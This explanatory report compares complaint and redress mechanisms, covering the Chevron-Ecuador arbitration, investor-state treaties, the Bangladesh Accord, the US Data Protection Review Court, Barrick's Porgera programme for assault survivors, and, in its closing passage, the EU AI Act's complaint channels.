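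Nobody has a right to a judgment that their lawyers bought. That justifies blocking the US$9.5 billion judgment, but not leaving thousands of villagers, most of whom knew nothing of any bribe, without another hearing. The arbitrators could not order one against Chevron because they could rule only on Ecuador's duties to Chevron.

In November 2025 the arbitrators ruled on damages, which consisted mostly of Chevron's legal bills. Chevron had asked for about US$793 million in fees and expenses, plus other losses and interest. The arbitrators cut the claim heavily. For example, they allowed only 15% of the US$323 million claimed for the case against Donziger, or about US$48 million. They acknowledged that Chevron might have brought that case partly to bankrupt its opponents or deter others from suing, but did not decide whether it had.

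Transnational Dispute Management's *Chevron Corporation and Texaco Petroleum Company v Republic of Ecuador* (2026) gives the corrected award as just over US$215 million plus interest. Chevron and Ecuador both presented it as a victory. Ecuador's state attorney, the Procuraduría General del Estado, said the country had avoided paying more than US$3.3 billion, a reduction of 93.4%. Mealey's *Split Tribunal Awards Chevron More Than $220M In Fees For Ecuador Fight* (2025) put the award at just under a quarter of what Chevron sought. The state attorney evidently calculated the reduction from a much larger total, which may include years of interest.

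### What each side holds

On July 17, 2026, Chevron asked a federal court in Washington to enforce a binding but uncollected award against Ecuador under the New York Convention. With interest, the claim had reached US$224.4 million (Saldarriaga, 2026, *Ecuador afronta nueva demanda de Chevron en la Corte Federal*). Ecuador is also preparing for a further stage to decide who pays for the arbitration. It has few legal options left because Dutch courts have upheld the six earlier awards.

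The villagers say their judgment is still valid in Ecuador, but they have not collected any money from it. Their organisation, UDAPT, represents more than 30,000 people and has asked the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to take up the case. In a December statement, UDAPT (2025) also urged an Ecuadorian judge to seize the money that Ecuador owes Chevron.

The second idea is ingenious because the award is the first large Chevron asset in years that an Ecuadorian court could reach. But a judge who seized it would be enforcing the judgment that the arbitrators told Ecuador to make unenforceable, and Chevron could bring a new claim. Entrepueblos says Ecuador has already paid Chevron nearly US$400 million, but that total includes the unpaid award and Ecuador's own legal costs. The only payment it identifies is US$112 million from an earlier arbitration.

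### What communities can do inside an arbitration

People harmed by a project can ask to make a written submission as a non-party, often called an *amicus curiae* ("friend of the court") brief. Under ICSID's rules, the arbitrators consider whether the submission would help them by adding a perspective that the company and the government lack. If allowed, non-parties can explain, for example, how a mine affected their river. They usually cannot question witnesses or see all the evidence, and they cannot appeal.

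Permission is far from certain. In 2011, the arbitrators in the Chevron case turned down a request from an Ecuadorian foundation and IISD. In 2012, arbitrators in a case about farms in Zimbabwe refused to hear Indigenous communities who claimed the same land, partly because neither the investors nor the government had raised Indigenous rights.

A government can also bring a counterclaim, which asks the arbitrators to make the investor pay. In the best-known example, *Urbaser v. Argentina*, two Spanish shareholders in a water company near Buenos Aires brought a claim after Argentina's financial crisis of 2001. Argentina counterclaimed that the company had failed to invest in the network and so had violated residents' human right to water. In 2016 the arbitrators agreed to consider the counterclaim and accepted that international law can forbid companies to violate human rights. But they dismissed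 the counterclaim because they held that international law did not oblige this company to supply water.

Counterclaims based on a country's own environmental law have been more successful. In 2017 arbitrators ordered the American company Burlington Resources to pay Ecuador about US$42 million, mostly to clean up oil fields in the Amazon. On the same day they ordered Ecuador to pay Burlington about US$380 million for taking over its investment.

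Residents of those oil fields could not have brought the Burlington counterclaim themselves, and had no right to the money. A counterclaim belongs to the government and is possible only after an investor has sued. The government may also not want to raise the issue of pollution, for instance if its own oil company helped cause it. A non-party submission does not depend on the government, but it only gives the arbitrators information. The arbitrators cannot award anything to the people who file it, because the treaty protects only investors.

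### The case for and against a procedure only investors can use

Defenders of the system point out that foreign investors are outsiders too. They cannot vote, and local judges may side with their own government. A company that has built a mine cannot move it if the government changes the terms. Before these treaties, such a company depended on its home government, which might do nothing or far too much. In 1902 Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela's ports over debts and other claims of their citizens. Arbitration is a considerable improvement on that, and Chevron did face a corrupt judge.

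Governments also agreed to this system, whereas Texaco dug its pits without any villager's consent. Critics call the treaties unbalanced because they give investors rights and an international forum for enforcing them, but give neither to people harmed by investors. IISD notes that only investors can bring claims, and that a government that wins can usually recover at most its legal costs.

Being an outsider therefore can't explain why investors have a claim and villagers don't. The villagers near Lago Agrio could at least vote in Ecuador, but had no vote in Texaco's decisions and couldn't get a hearing in its home country. By the defenders' own reasoning, the villagers needed a neutral forum as much as Chevron did.

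The other main criticism is that the threat of a claim deters governments from protecting the public. Investors have challenged coal phase-outs in Germany, Canada and the Netherlands. According to UNCTAD, Canada won two of its cases because the arbitrators lacked jurisdiction, the Dutch cases ended without a ruling, and the German case was still pending when UNCTAD reported. But even a claim that later fails can deter a government. New Zealand put off plain packaging for cigarettes while Australia was defending the same policy against Philip Morris, which lost its arbitration in 2015. Nobody knows how often governments are deterred, because they rarely announce that they have dropped a plan for fear of being sued.

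### Why governments agreed to binding awards

UNCTAD counts more than 2,600 investment agreements in force, even though most governments dislike having outsiders judge their decisions. Many date from the 1990s, when poorer countries were competing for foreign capital and an investor who feared losing a factory could build it elsewhere. A government could promise to treat investors fairly, but they had little reason to trust the promise if the same government would later judge whether it had kept it. Accepting arbitration abroad made the promise more believable.

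The treaties may have attracted less investment than governments hoped. Economists disagree about the size of the effect, and Brazil has drawn a great deal of investment without bringing into force any treaty that allows investor-state claims. A country with a huge market can attract investors without such a treaty, but the governments that most need foreign capital are the least able to refuse one.

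Some governments are now withdrawing their consent to arbitration. UNCTAD reports that 42% of investment agreements signed since 2021 let only governments bring disputes. It also reports that the European Union and Indonesia have negotiated a deal that protects investors without giving them access to arbitration. These changes will take a long time to have much effect, because 85% of the treaties in force date from 2010 or earlier. Many also protect existing investments for ten years or more after a government cancels the treaty.

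Villagers have no comparable bargaining power. They have no capital to offer a government or take elsewhere, so no government has needed to attract them by promising arbitration.

### Arbitration for communities and workers

Some lawyers have tried to adapt arbitration for people harmed by companies. In 2019 a group led by Bruno Simma, a former judge of the International Court of Justice, published the Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration. The rules allow for public hearings, protection for witnesses who fear reprisals, and help for parties who lack lawyers or money. In principle, a villager could win an award against a parent company and enforce it in dozens of countries, in the same courts where Chevron could enforce its own award.

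But the company has to agree to take part, which it can do after a disaster or beforehand in a contract with a lender or customer. A company that expects to lose has little reason to volunteer, and no case under the Rules is publicly known. The UN Human Rights Council has been working since 2014 on a treaty that could impose duties on companies without their consent. Ecuador chairs the talks. Entrepueblos says the draft would make it easier to hold parent companies responsible for their subsidiaries, and blames rich countries, including EU members, for holding it up.

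Clothing workers in Bangladesh came closer to having the arbitration rights that investors have. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Within weeks, dozens of fashion brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and more than 200 eventually joined. Individual workers' complaints under the Accord mostly concerned their factories, but a separate clause let the unions take the brands to binding arbitration, with awards enforceable under the New York Convention.

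The unions used the clause twice in 2016. They argued that two brands had not made their suppliers fix dangerous factories on time, and had not helped to make the repairs affordable. In 2017 the arbitrators ruled that the claims could go ahead. Both brands then settled, one in December 2017 and the other in January 2018. The second agreed to pay US$2.3 million, of which US$2 million was for repairs at more than 150 factories and US$300,000 was for a union fund that supports workers. Most terms of the first settlement are confidential, and so are both brands' names.

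The arbitrators never decided whether either brand had broken the Accord, and workers could not have brought the cases without the unions. Still, the unions obtained money for safer factories within two years, while the villagers in Ecuador have received nothing in more than thirty. The brands had accepted arbitration in 2013, when the collapse was front-page news and they might have lost customers by refusing to sign, so they could not refuse it when the unions later filed their claims.

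## The US Data Protection Review Court

Like the fashion brands in Bangladesh, the United States had a commercial reason to accept binding decisions about its conduct, because American companies needed data from Europe. Since 2023, Europeans who think American intelligence agencies have handled their data unlawfully have been able to complain, and to appeal to the Data Protection Review Court, whose orders bind the agencies.

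### Two data deals that European judges struck down

American law lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant. EU law generally forbids companies from sending personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. Since 2000 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has declared American protection adequate three times, each under a new arrangement with Washington. The European Court of Justice struck down the first in 2015 and the second, called Privacy Shield, in 2020. Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer, brought both cases. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, an article by his campaign group noyb, attributes the rulings to American surveillance laws and the lack of judicial remedies.

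Privacy Shield let Europeans complain to an ombudsperson, a senior official in the US State Department. The judges found that this official reported to the Secretary of State, had no particular protection against dismissal, and could not make decisions that bound the intelligence agencies.

President Joe Biden responded in October 2022 with Executive Order 14086, which created the present procedure. As in the Kadi cases over UN sanctions, European judges had forced the creation of a complaint body. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2022) described the order as a response to the European court's concerns and valued the economic relationship that depended on data transfers at US$7.1 trillion. The Commission approved the third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023.

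### How a complaint proceeds

Suppose a journalist in Lisbon suspects that an American agency has read her emails, which her provider stores in the United States. According to the US intelligence community's web page *Signals Intelligence Redress Mechanism*, she has to complain through a public authority at home rather than directly to the US government. The authority checks her identity and whether the complaint is complete. In Portugal this is the data protection authority, which passes the complaint to the secretariat of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body that coordinates Europe's privacy regulators. The EDPB then forwards it to the United States (EDPB, 2026).

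A complainant does not have to prove that anyone spied on her, which is a considerable advantage over suing in an ordinary American court. In 2013 the US Supreme Court threw out a challenge to warrantless surveillance of foreigners because the people suing could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or would soon do so.

The first reviewer is the Civil Liberties Protection Officer, who works for the Director of National Intelligence, the head of the American intelligence community. The White House's *Executive Order on Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (2022) requires the officer to examine the classified files, decide whether an agency broke American law in handling the journalist's data, and order a remedy if it did. The agencies must comply. The Director may not interfere with the review or dismiss the officer over it, except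 for misconduct, incapacity or similar reasons. But the officer must give "appropriate deference" to the judgments of national security officials.

Either the journalist or an agency can then appeal to the Review Court. Her appeal goes through the same European offices to the Justice Department, which passes it to the court (EDPB, 2024). Three judges hear the appeal and can replace the officer's decision with their own. The Attorney General appoints the judges from among lawyers outside the government with experience in privacy and national security law.

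The journalist cannot see the evidence, so the judges choose a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, to argue for her interests. The advocate can read the secret file but may not freely discuss the case with her. If the file includes information about someone else with the same name, she will probably never get the chance to point out the mistake. The UN sanctions Ombudsperson can at least question petitioners about the allegations.

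If she wins, the agency may have to delete her data, stop collecting it, restrict who can see it, or recall intelligence reports that used it. The order does not mention compensation. It requires any remedy to be narrow and to disturb intelligence work as little as possible.

A foreigner can complain only that an agency broke American rules, much as a compliance review at a development bank considers only whether the bank broke its own rules. Executive Order 14086 permits surveillance for 12 purposes, which range from stopping terrorism to understanding the intentions of foreign governments. The president can add purposes, and can keep the additions secret if publishing them would endanger national security. If an agency read a foreigner's emails for a permitted purpose and followed the rules, the foreigner has no grounds for complaint.

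### A reply that reveals nothing

At the end of each stage, the journalist's home authority forwards her a standard statement that the review either found no violation or led to an order for a remedy. The wording is the same whether she won, lost or was never under surveillance.

She must therefore decide whether to appeal without knowing whether she has already won. If she won and an agency appeals, the Review Court does not have to tell her the outcome, because the order requires it to notify complainants only about appeals they filed. At least every five years, the US Commerce Department must ask whether the agencies have declassified anything about her case, and tell her if they have.

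There is a good reason for this secrecy, since a foreign spy could otherwise file a complaint to find out whether the Americans were watching. Reassuring only the people who had not been watched would not help, because everyone else could infer that they had been. But the secrecy also means that neither the journalist nor Portugal's data protection authority can check whether an agency deleted her emails, whereas the residents of Olkaria could count the houses that the World Bank's borrower had built for them.

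### Two complaints in almost three years

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a US agency outside the intelligence agencies, monitors the complaint procedure. It advises on how counterterrorism programmes affect privacy, and the executive order encourages it to review the handling of complaints every year. Most of the known figures on the procedure come from its statements.

DataGuidance's *USA* (2024) reports that no qualifying complaint had arrived by November 2024, sixteen months after the procedure opened. A year later there was one, still pending, so PCLOB (2025) could not certify that the system was working as the order required. In the latest count, confirmed by American official Alex Greenstein, the officer had reviewed one complaint and had a second pending (LaCasse, *IAPP Global Summit 2026*, 2026). There is no public record of the Review Court deciding a case.

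Two is a tiny number for a procedure open to hundreds of millions of people, but it is poor evidence that the agencies seldom break the rules. The UN Ombudsperson has accepted more than 100 petitions from a sanctions list of a few hundred names, but people on that list know they are on it. Few targets of surveillance ever learn about it, and those who suspect it have little to gain from a reply that contains no information. The procedure also covers only data that reached the United States after July 10, 2023, according to the EDPB's complaint form (2026).

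### Which countries qualify

The executive order promises to respect the privacy of all people "regardless of their nationality or wherever they might reside". But it allows complaints only about data sent from a "qualifying state". The Attorney General can designate a country if its laws protect Americans' data from its own spies, it allows commercial data to flow to the United States, and the designation serves American national interests. The Attorney General can also withdraw the designation.

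By the end of 2024, the qualifying states were the 27 EU members, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. A journalist in Lagos cannot use the procedure if a US agency unlawfully reads emails sent from there to American servers. The qualifying states all have privacy laws that could interrupt data transfers American companies depend on. Limiting the procedure to these states fits the United States' reason for creating it, but excludes most of the foreigners whose communications the agencies can collect.

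### The *Latombe* case

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's 2023 decision. He argued, among other things, that the Review Court depended on the American executive and was not a proper tribunal, because European law requires a legislature to establish tribunals and an executive order had created this one.

The General Court rejected Latombe's case on September 3, 2025, pointing to the safeguards around the appointment and work of the review court's judges. PPC Land's *EU court dismisses challenge to US data privacy framework in Latombe case* quotes its finding that only the Attorney General can dismiss those judges, "and only for cause". The General Court also held that the text setting up the tribunal had to guarantee its independence but could be any kind of text, so an executive order could be enough.

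The court judged American protections as they stood in July 2023, when Biden was president. The legal blog EU Law Analysis (2025) objects that earlier rulings had taken account of later events. The conventional explanation is that the EU's courts normally consider the facts at the time a decision was made when someone asks them directly to annul it, whereas Schrems's cases reached them as questions from an Irish court. Even so, the ruling is little guide to whether the Review Court is independent under Donald Trump. The judges left that to the Commission, which can amend or repeal its decision if American protections weaken, as Agence Europe's *General Court dismisses action seeking annulment of transatlantic framework* notes.

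Latombe appealed to the European Court of Justice on October 31, 2025. *Case C-703/25 P* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists four grounds. Two concern the Review Court: the rules for appointing and dismissing its judges, and its basis in an executive order. The other two concern bulk collection of data. The appeal was still pending on November 19, 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). Schrems's team is preparing a separate challenge.

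### An oversight board with one member

In January 2025 the Trump administration pressed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) to resign, then removed them, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. Two of the removed members, LeBlanc and Felten, sued, arguing in their *Complaint* (2025) that Congress had created the board to provide independent oversight. A trial judge agreed that May, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold, and Williams was still the only member in 2026.

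The board has kept working. ISOC Live's *Keynote with Beth Williams* (2025) describes a policy, adopted before the removals, that lets staff continue their work even when the board has only one member. In *International Cooperation for Data Governance*, a speech in Venice, Williams (2026) called the past year the most productive in the agency's history. One of the agency's reports found that every intelligence agency had updated its rules to comply with the executive order. Williams also said that staff were reviewing how the first complaint had been handled and would publish a report later in the year. As of mid-November, PCLOB's *Events and Press* page did not list that report.

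PCLOB does not decide complaints, so the removals did not directly affect the Review Court's judges, but they did weaken outside scrutiny. Complainants cannot tell whether the procedure works, and European regulators and the press cannot see the classified decisions. The board can see the files and publish what it finds. The Commission was counting on this. In its first review of the arrangement, it said it would watch for the board's reports on the complaint procedure, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. Those reports now depend on one person, Williams, who has seen the president remove three colleagues. Williams may be entirely fair, but a favourable report will carry less weight with anyone who doubts the administration.

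The removals also show that an official may have little protection from a president who wants to fire them. The executive order forbids the Attorney General to dismiss Review Court judges without cause, but it does not mention dismissal by the president.

### What a president could undo

Biden created the procedure by executive order, and any president can revoke it the same way, without asking Congress. Schrems's group, noyb, considers this decisive. After the *Latombe* ruling, its *EU-US Data Transfers* objected that the Review Court's independence rests on an executive order rather than a law.

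A statute protecting the Review Court's judges from removal might not survive a legal challenge. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, without cause, although a statute said otherwise. The same reasoning could apply to the Review Court. Congress could avoid the problem by sending complaints to ordinary federal judges, who hold office for life.

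After the ruling, the EDPB asked the Commission to review the data arrangement. Louisa Klingvall, the Commission official in charge, said at the conference Duball covered that the ruling chiefly concerns the commercial side of the arrangement, not government surveillance. The FTC does enforce companies' privacy promises and plays no part in surveillance complaints. But the argument that a president may control executive officials applies at least as strongly to the Review Court, whose judges have never had a statute protecting them from removal.

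American self-interest is the best reason to expect the order to survive. Trump revoked dozens of Biden's orders on his first day back in office but kept this one, and his officials defend the arrangement in public. More than 3,700 companies have joined it. Many others send data under standard contracts, but revoking the order would endanger those transfers too, because the complaint procedure covers data sent by any legal route. Greenstein, who runs the arrangement for the Commerce Department, now values the transatlantic economic relationship at US$9.8 trillion.

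This gives a president a strong reason to preserve the Review Court, but a much weaker one to keep it effective. Revoking the order would be public and would probably end the arrangement. An Attorney General could instead appoint more compliant judges, and complainants would still receive the same sentence in reply.

Europeans also cannot rely on the Commission to suspend the arrangement, since European companies need the transfers too. The Commission approved all three arrangements, and judges ended the first two. The Commission's next review is due in 2027. The first eight judges of the Review Court took office in November 2023 for four-year terms, so the Attorney General will be able to replace them that same year without dismissing anyone.

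## The Porgera remedy programme and the charge that complaint channels protect power

A complaint procedure can survive for years without doing complainants much good. Some critics argue that many procedures mainly help the institutions that run them, by making those institutions look accountable and keeping their opponents busy. Barrick Gold, a Canadian mining company, created a programme for women whom employees had sexually assaulted at its Porgera mine in Papua New Guinea. The programme is a good test of the critics' charge, and two detailed studies have examined it, one by human rights lawyers who had investigated the mine for years and one that Barrick paid for.

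### The assaults and the programme

The Porgera gold mine opened in 1989 in the highlands of Enga province, and Barrick bought 95% of it in 2006. The mine had taken land where local people grew food, and many of them searched its waste dumps for gold. *Righting Wrongs?* (Knuckey and Giannini 2015), a study by the human rights clinics of Columbia and Harvard law schools, describes how guards on patrol, sometimes in groups of five or more, beat and raped women they found on the dumps. Many women did not go to the police because they feared retribution, and those who did said the police took no action. Some also hid the assault from their husbands, who might beat them or demand the return of the bride price.

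Local groups and foreign campaigners raised the allegations for years, and Barrick responded poorly until 2010, when it commissioned an internal investigation. It dismissed 14 employees, began monitoring its guards more closely and publicly acknowledged the assaults. The police made four arrests, but the clinics knew of no convictions by late 2015.

In October 2012 Barrick opened a programme called Olgeta Meri Igat Raits ("All Women Have Rights"). Barrick designed and funded it, an association Barrick had created oversaw it, and Cardno, an Australian contractor, ran it. A woman could claim if an employee of the mine had sexually assaulted her between 1990 and 2010. The programme did not cover other violence, such as beatings or shootings. Staff judged whether a woman's account was truthful without demanding the proof a court would require, and a former chief magistrate of Papua New Guinea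 made the decision. Women appealed 31 refusals, and 19 were overturned.

| Claims to the Porgera programme | Number |
|---|---|
| Filed | 253 |
| Eligible | 137 |
| Settled through the programme | 119 |
| Withdrawn and settled separately | 11 |
| Ended because the claimant died or stopped taking part | 7 |

Staff relied on word of mouth instead of public announcements to protect claimants' privacy, and the main filing period lasted only seven months. Dozens of women may have missed it, according to *In Search of Justice* (Jungk, 2018), a study by the non-profit consultancy BSR that Barrick and its local subsidiary paid for.

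At first, women understood that the company was offering them items such as chickens and second-hand clothes. They were furious, and the programme switched to cash payments. The agreements the clinics saw typically gave each woman 15,000 kina (about US$5,900), along with services such as medical care, counselling, business training and school fees. Barrick put the average value of a package at 23,630 kina.

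### The waiver

To receive a package, a woman had to give up "any claim for compensation, or any civil legal action" related to the assault, in Papua New Guinea or anywhere else. The waiver protected the joint venture that ran the mine, the association that oversaw the programme and Barrick. After criticism, Barrick added wording to make clear that the waiver did not affect criminal cases.

Barrick said it wanted a final settlement and did not want to pay twice for the same injury. MiningWatch Canada, a campaign group, asked the UN human rights office whether such a waiver was legitimate. The office replied in July 2013 that companies should avoid imposing waivers "as far as possible", but that international standards did not prohibit them.

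There is a reasonable argument for waivers. A company will usually pay more if the payment ends the dispute, and people who settle lawsuits routinely give up the right to bring the same claim again. But those people normally have a lawyer who can tell them what the claim is worth and what will happen if they refuse to settle.

The women at Porgera could consult a lawyer who worked in the programme's office and was paid by it. She explained the procedure and the waiver but did not negotiate for them, and a person familiar with the programme told the clinics that she did not advise them on whether they could realistically sue abroad. Barrick also offered to help pay for a lawyer of their own choosing, but nobody accepted, and Jungk could not establish whether the women fully knew about the offer. One woman said, "I didn't know there could be people to fight for me." She told the clinics she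 had signed because she thought she would otherwise get nothing.

Knuckey and Giannini suggest deducting the package from any later court award. This would prevent double payment but would not give the company a final settlement. They would accept a waiver only if the company could show that claimants had negotiated on roughly equal terms, which they plainly had not done here.

### Eleven women with outside lawyers

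Eleven women refused the packages. Their lawyers, from the American group EarthRights International, prepared to sue Barrick, and in April 2015 Barrick settled their claims, along with three over deaths at the mine. The terms are confidential, but people in Porgera widely report that each of the eleven received 200,000 kina (about US$75,000).

When the news spread, the women who had signed waivers organised and demanded the same amount. In June 2015 Barrick offered each of them another 30,000 kina, which brought the cash for each woman to roughly 50,000 kina, or US$20,000. Barrick said it had set the amount with the experts who oversaw the programme. Jungk suspects the offer matched a payment the eleven had received under the programme as part of their settlement. The 119 women then asked for a further 150,000 kina each and took their case to the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights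 in 2016. Barrick said it did not intend to pay more.

The comparison between the two groups is imperfect, since EarthRights may have represented women with stronger claims. The extra 30,000 kina is better evidence, because the women's injuries were the same when they received it as when they signed the agreements. In between, they had learned what others were getting and had asked for more as a group.

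### What the two studies found

The clinics conducted more than 130 interviews for their study between 2011 and 2015. They spoke to women who had accepted packages, women who had refused them and women Cardno suggested, and asked everyone for positive comments as well as complaints. They compared the answers with documents such as signed agreements. They credit Barrick with giving many women a remedy they probably would not have got otherwise. But they conclude that it consulted survivors too little and excluded other kinds of violence without good reason, and that it should cancel the waivers. The interviewees were not a random sample, and the clinics were not entirely detached, because they had worked with EarthRights.

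Barrick hired Yousuf Aftab of the consultancy Enodo Rights to carry out the other assessment. Aftab explains in *Pillar III on the Ground* (2016) that he scored the programme on 26 indicators drawn from the UN Guiding Principles and international law, with an external committee overseeing his work. The study included a survey of 62 women who had taken part in the programme, and a human rights lawyer from the Highlands interviewed the survivors.

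Aftab praised the programme's design but found that the people running it had not respected its safeguards, including independent legal advice. Most of the women interviewed said relatives had abused them and forced them to hand over most or all of the money. Aftab thought successful claimants were often worse off than before they applied, but he also judged the remedies "equitable, even generous".

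The word "generous" depends on Aftab's comparison with a 2010 case, in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered Mexico to pay US$60,000 to a woman whom soldiers had raped. Average income in Papua New Guinea was about a sixth of Mexico's, so he treated US$9,804 as the equivalent there. EarthRights International objected that this makes it cheaper to rape poor women. It instead compared what the money could buy, and calculated that a Porgera claimant would need US$80,000 to match the Mexican award. The final US$20,000 is about twice Aftab's figure and a quarter of EarthRights'.

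Aftab (2016), in *Rights-Compatible Remedy*, replied that he had applied what he believed were undisputed principles of international law. Income is relevant to lost wages, but the Mexican award was for suffering, and it is hard to see why suffering should be worth less in a poor country. Barrick had a better defence, because it had based the original payment on the highest awards that Papua New Guinea's courts had made in rape cases.

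The two sides also disagreed about who was to blame for the thefts. Experts on sexual violence in Papua New Guinea had warned Barrick against paying cash, and Aftab argued that foreign campaigners had pushed the programme into doing so. EarthRights answered that the women themselves had wanted cash and had a right to decide. It suggested that the programme could have helped women in danger move away and checked on them after they were paid.

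### The critique as an argument

The critics' case against programmes like this one has five premises:

1. The institution accused of harm designs the complaint channel, pays for it and sets its limits.
2. The channel treats a shared injustice as a series of private cases, so complainants bargain alone.
3. It draws them away from courts and protest.
4. It supplies the institution with evidence of good conduct.
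5. It leaves the decision that led to the harm untouched.

If all five are true, the institution becomes safer from challenge while outsiders remain as exposed as before. This could happen even if Barrick Gold developed the programme in good faith, as both the company and Aftab say it did.

Knuckey and Giannini found that women who bargained alone or had weaker representation got less. The anthropologist Laura Nader had earlier made a similar criticism of the growth of mediation in the United States, arguing that it turned disputes about justice into personal conflicts that people were expected to smooth over.

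The concern about courts also predates company programmes. In *Against Settlement* (1984), the American legal scholar Owen Fiss argued that poor claimants often settle because they need money at once, and that a settlement deprives the public of a judgment. At Porgera, the waiver ruled out civil suits. Such a suit was plausible, since in July 2013 an Ontario court allowed Guatemalan women to pursue claims against another Canadian mining company, Hudbay, over gang rapes during an eviction.

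Knuckey and Giannini warn that company programmes may serve to limit liability and improve reputations. Barrick Gold used Aftab's assessment in this way when the 119 women asked for equal payments, citing his finding that the remedies were fair and generous. The same assessment had found many women "disaffected, stigmatized and abused", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Executive Summary* (2016). EarthRights adds that consultants who depend on companies for work have a reason to please them, even if nobody interferes with a particular report.

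Balakrishnan Rajagopal made a broader version of the argument in *International Law from Below* (2003). He argued that bodies such as the World Bank have grown partly by taking on new tasks in response to resistance from poor countries. On this account, a complaint office can help a bank keep lending for dams by giving it a way to deal with the people who object to them.

The underlying decision at Porgera was to run a large mine among people who had lost their gardens. Many residents wanted the company to move them elsewhere, but the programme could not consider relocation. The terms of the mine changed only after the government refused to extend the lease in 2020. The mine closed, then reopened with Papua New Guinean owners holding 51%. Even so, the chairman of the Porgera Landowners Association said in 2025 that local landowners had often gained little from three decades of mining.

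### Replies to the critique

Defenders of complaint channels can answer that the channels rarely divert people from court, because most complainants have no court to go to. This is largely true at Porgera, where the local courts were weak, the police were themselves accused of abuses, and only a few women had foreign lawyers. Without the programme, most of the 119 would probably have received nothing. Lawsuits can also take a long time. MiningWatch Canada's *From Marinduque to Pax Silica* (2026) welcomes a $100 million settlement between Barrick and a Philippine province, which a court approved in October 2025 after a decades-long struggle.

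But this reply justifies offering the money, not the waiver. If the women had no realistic prospect of suing, the waiver was worth little to Barrick, and the company could have left it out. If they did, they gave up something valuable without proper advice. Barrick might say that it could not know which women would find a lawyer and wanted protection against all of them. That would explain why it wanted a waiver, but Barrick would also be conceding that some women had something to lose by signing.

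Another reply is that complaints produce information people can use elsewhere. The fishermen at Tata Mundra used the findings of the IFC's watchdog in their lawsuit. This works less well with a company programme that keeps its case files private. Campaigners at Porgera relied mainly on the clinics' interviews and on agreements the women showed them. Some women were reluctant to speak because they thought the waiver forbade them to criticise Barrick.

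If the programme was meant to keep people quiet, it failed. In 2015 and 2016 residents submitted two further sets of claims, which brought the total to about 940, including those of the 119 women. They covered killings, pollution, land and work as well as sexual violence. Some were duplicates and some may have been false. Jungk found that the earlier payments had raised expectations of compensation. She also reports that women in Porgera had become more aware of their rights and more willing to talk about sexual violence.

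Claimants can also challenge evidence of a company's good conduct. Human Rights Watch's *UK Trial Challenges Gold Industry's 'Responsible Gold' Certification* (2026) describes a case due to open in London's High Court that October. The families of two men shot dead in 2019 at a Canadian-owned mine in Tanzania are challenging the industry's certification of its gold as responsible.

The remaining reply is that a weak channel can be strengthened. At the Williamson diamond mine in Tanzania, where guards also committed violence, the owner lets an outside monitor publish reports on its complaint mechanism. According to Petra Diamonds' *4th Independent Monitor Public IGM Report* (2025), the mechanism had to review some of its early decisions, and by early 2024 the monitor saw improvements but warned that the mechanism needed to deliver actual remedy faster. This is progress, though it depends on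 the owner's continued consent. An institution that can strengthen a channel can usually weaken it too, as the World Bank Group's board did when it overrode its own watchdog on Cambodian microfinance.

### How to tell restraint from legitimation

The critique and the replies predict different things, so evidence could help decide between them. The clearest sign that a complaint channel restrains an institution would be that the institution reversed a decision or changed a practice because of a complaint. Barrick reformed its security force, and the clinics believe that violence fell. But Barrick announced those reforms before the programme opened, after years of outside investigation, so they show the effect of publicity and not of the complaint channel.

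Cost is another indicator, because an institution that pays very little has little reason to change its behaviour. The cash for the 119 women came to about US$2.4 million, which Barrick took in every three hours or less in 2015, when its revenue was about US$9 billion. If each of the 119 had received what the eleven women reportedly did, the total would have been about US$9 million. That is still small for Barrick, but the prospect of paying that much per assault, and of a public trial, would give managers a stronger reason to supervise guards.

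It also matters whether complainants use the channel together with other tactics or instead of them. The 119 women at first relied on the channel alone, accepting packages individually and giving up the right to sue. They then campaigned as a group and more than doubled their money. They could do this because the eleven had refused to sign, so the women in the programme benefited from others' decision to stay out of it.

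Hardly anyone has tested these questions across many cases. The closest attempt is *Accountability or Appeasement?* (Crooks and Stedman, 2025), a Stanford thesis on what determines how far complaints get at the World Bank's Inspection Panel. Using case studies, the Panel's data and interviews, the thesis finds that the involvement of campaign groups made a significant difference, which supports the view that complaints work best alongside other pressure. But it concludes that the outcome ultimately depends on the Bank's management, as the critics would expect.

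The thesis measures how complaints move through the Panel's process, not whether people stopped protesting or the Bank changed its decisions. Campaign groups may also choose stronger cases. A better test would compare similar communities with and without access to a complaint channel and record over several years who sued, who protested, what the institution paid and whether it changed its plans.

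## Complaint channels under the EU AI Act

Barrick itself ran the complaint programme at Porgera, whereas under the EU's AI Act, complaints about an AI company go to a regulator that can fine it. The Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and for deployers, who use them in their work. National authorities enforce much of it. The AI Office, part of the European Commission in Brussels, enforces the rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It also supervises many of the products that developers build on their own general-purpose models.

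In summer 2026 the European Commission published details of three ways to report a breach to the AI Office. Anyone can use the *AI Act complaints tool*. The *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) serves companies that build products on another firm's model. The *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which opened in November 2025, takes reports from insiders.

| | General tool (Article 85) | Downstream channel (Article 89(2)) | Whistleblower tool |
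|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Any person or organisation | Providers of AI systems built on a general-purpose model | People with a professional link to a provider, such as employees |
| About what | AI systems that the AI Office supervises | A model provider's duties on documentation, copyright, security and systemic risk | Models, and AI systems that the AI Office supervises |
| What to submit | A detailed description and the country of the incident | Reasons, relevant facts and an explanation of why the company qualifies | A report, with any supporting documents |
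| Anonymous? | No | No | Yes |
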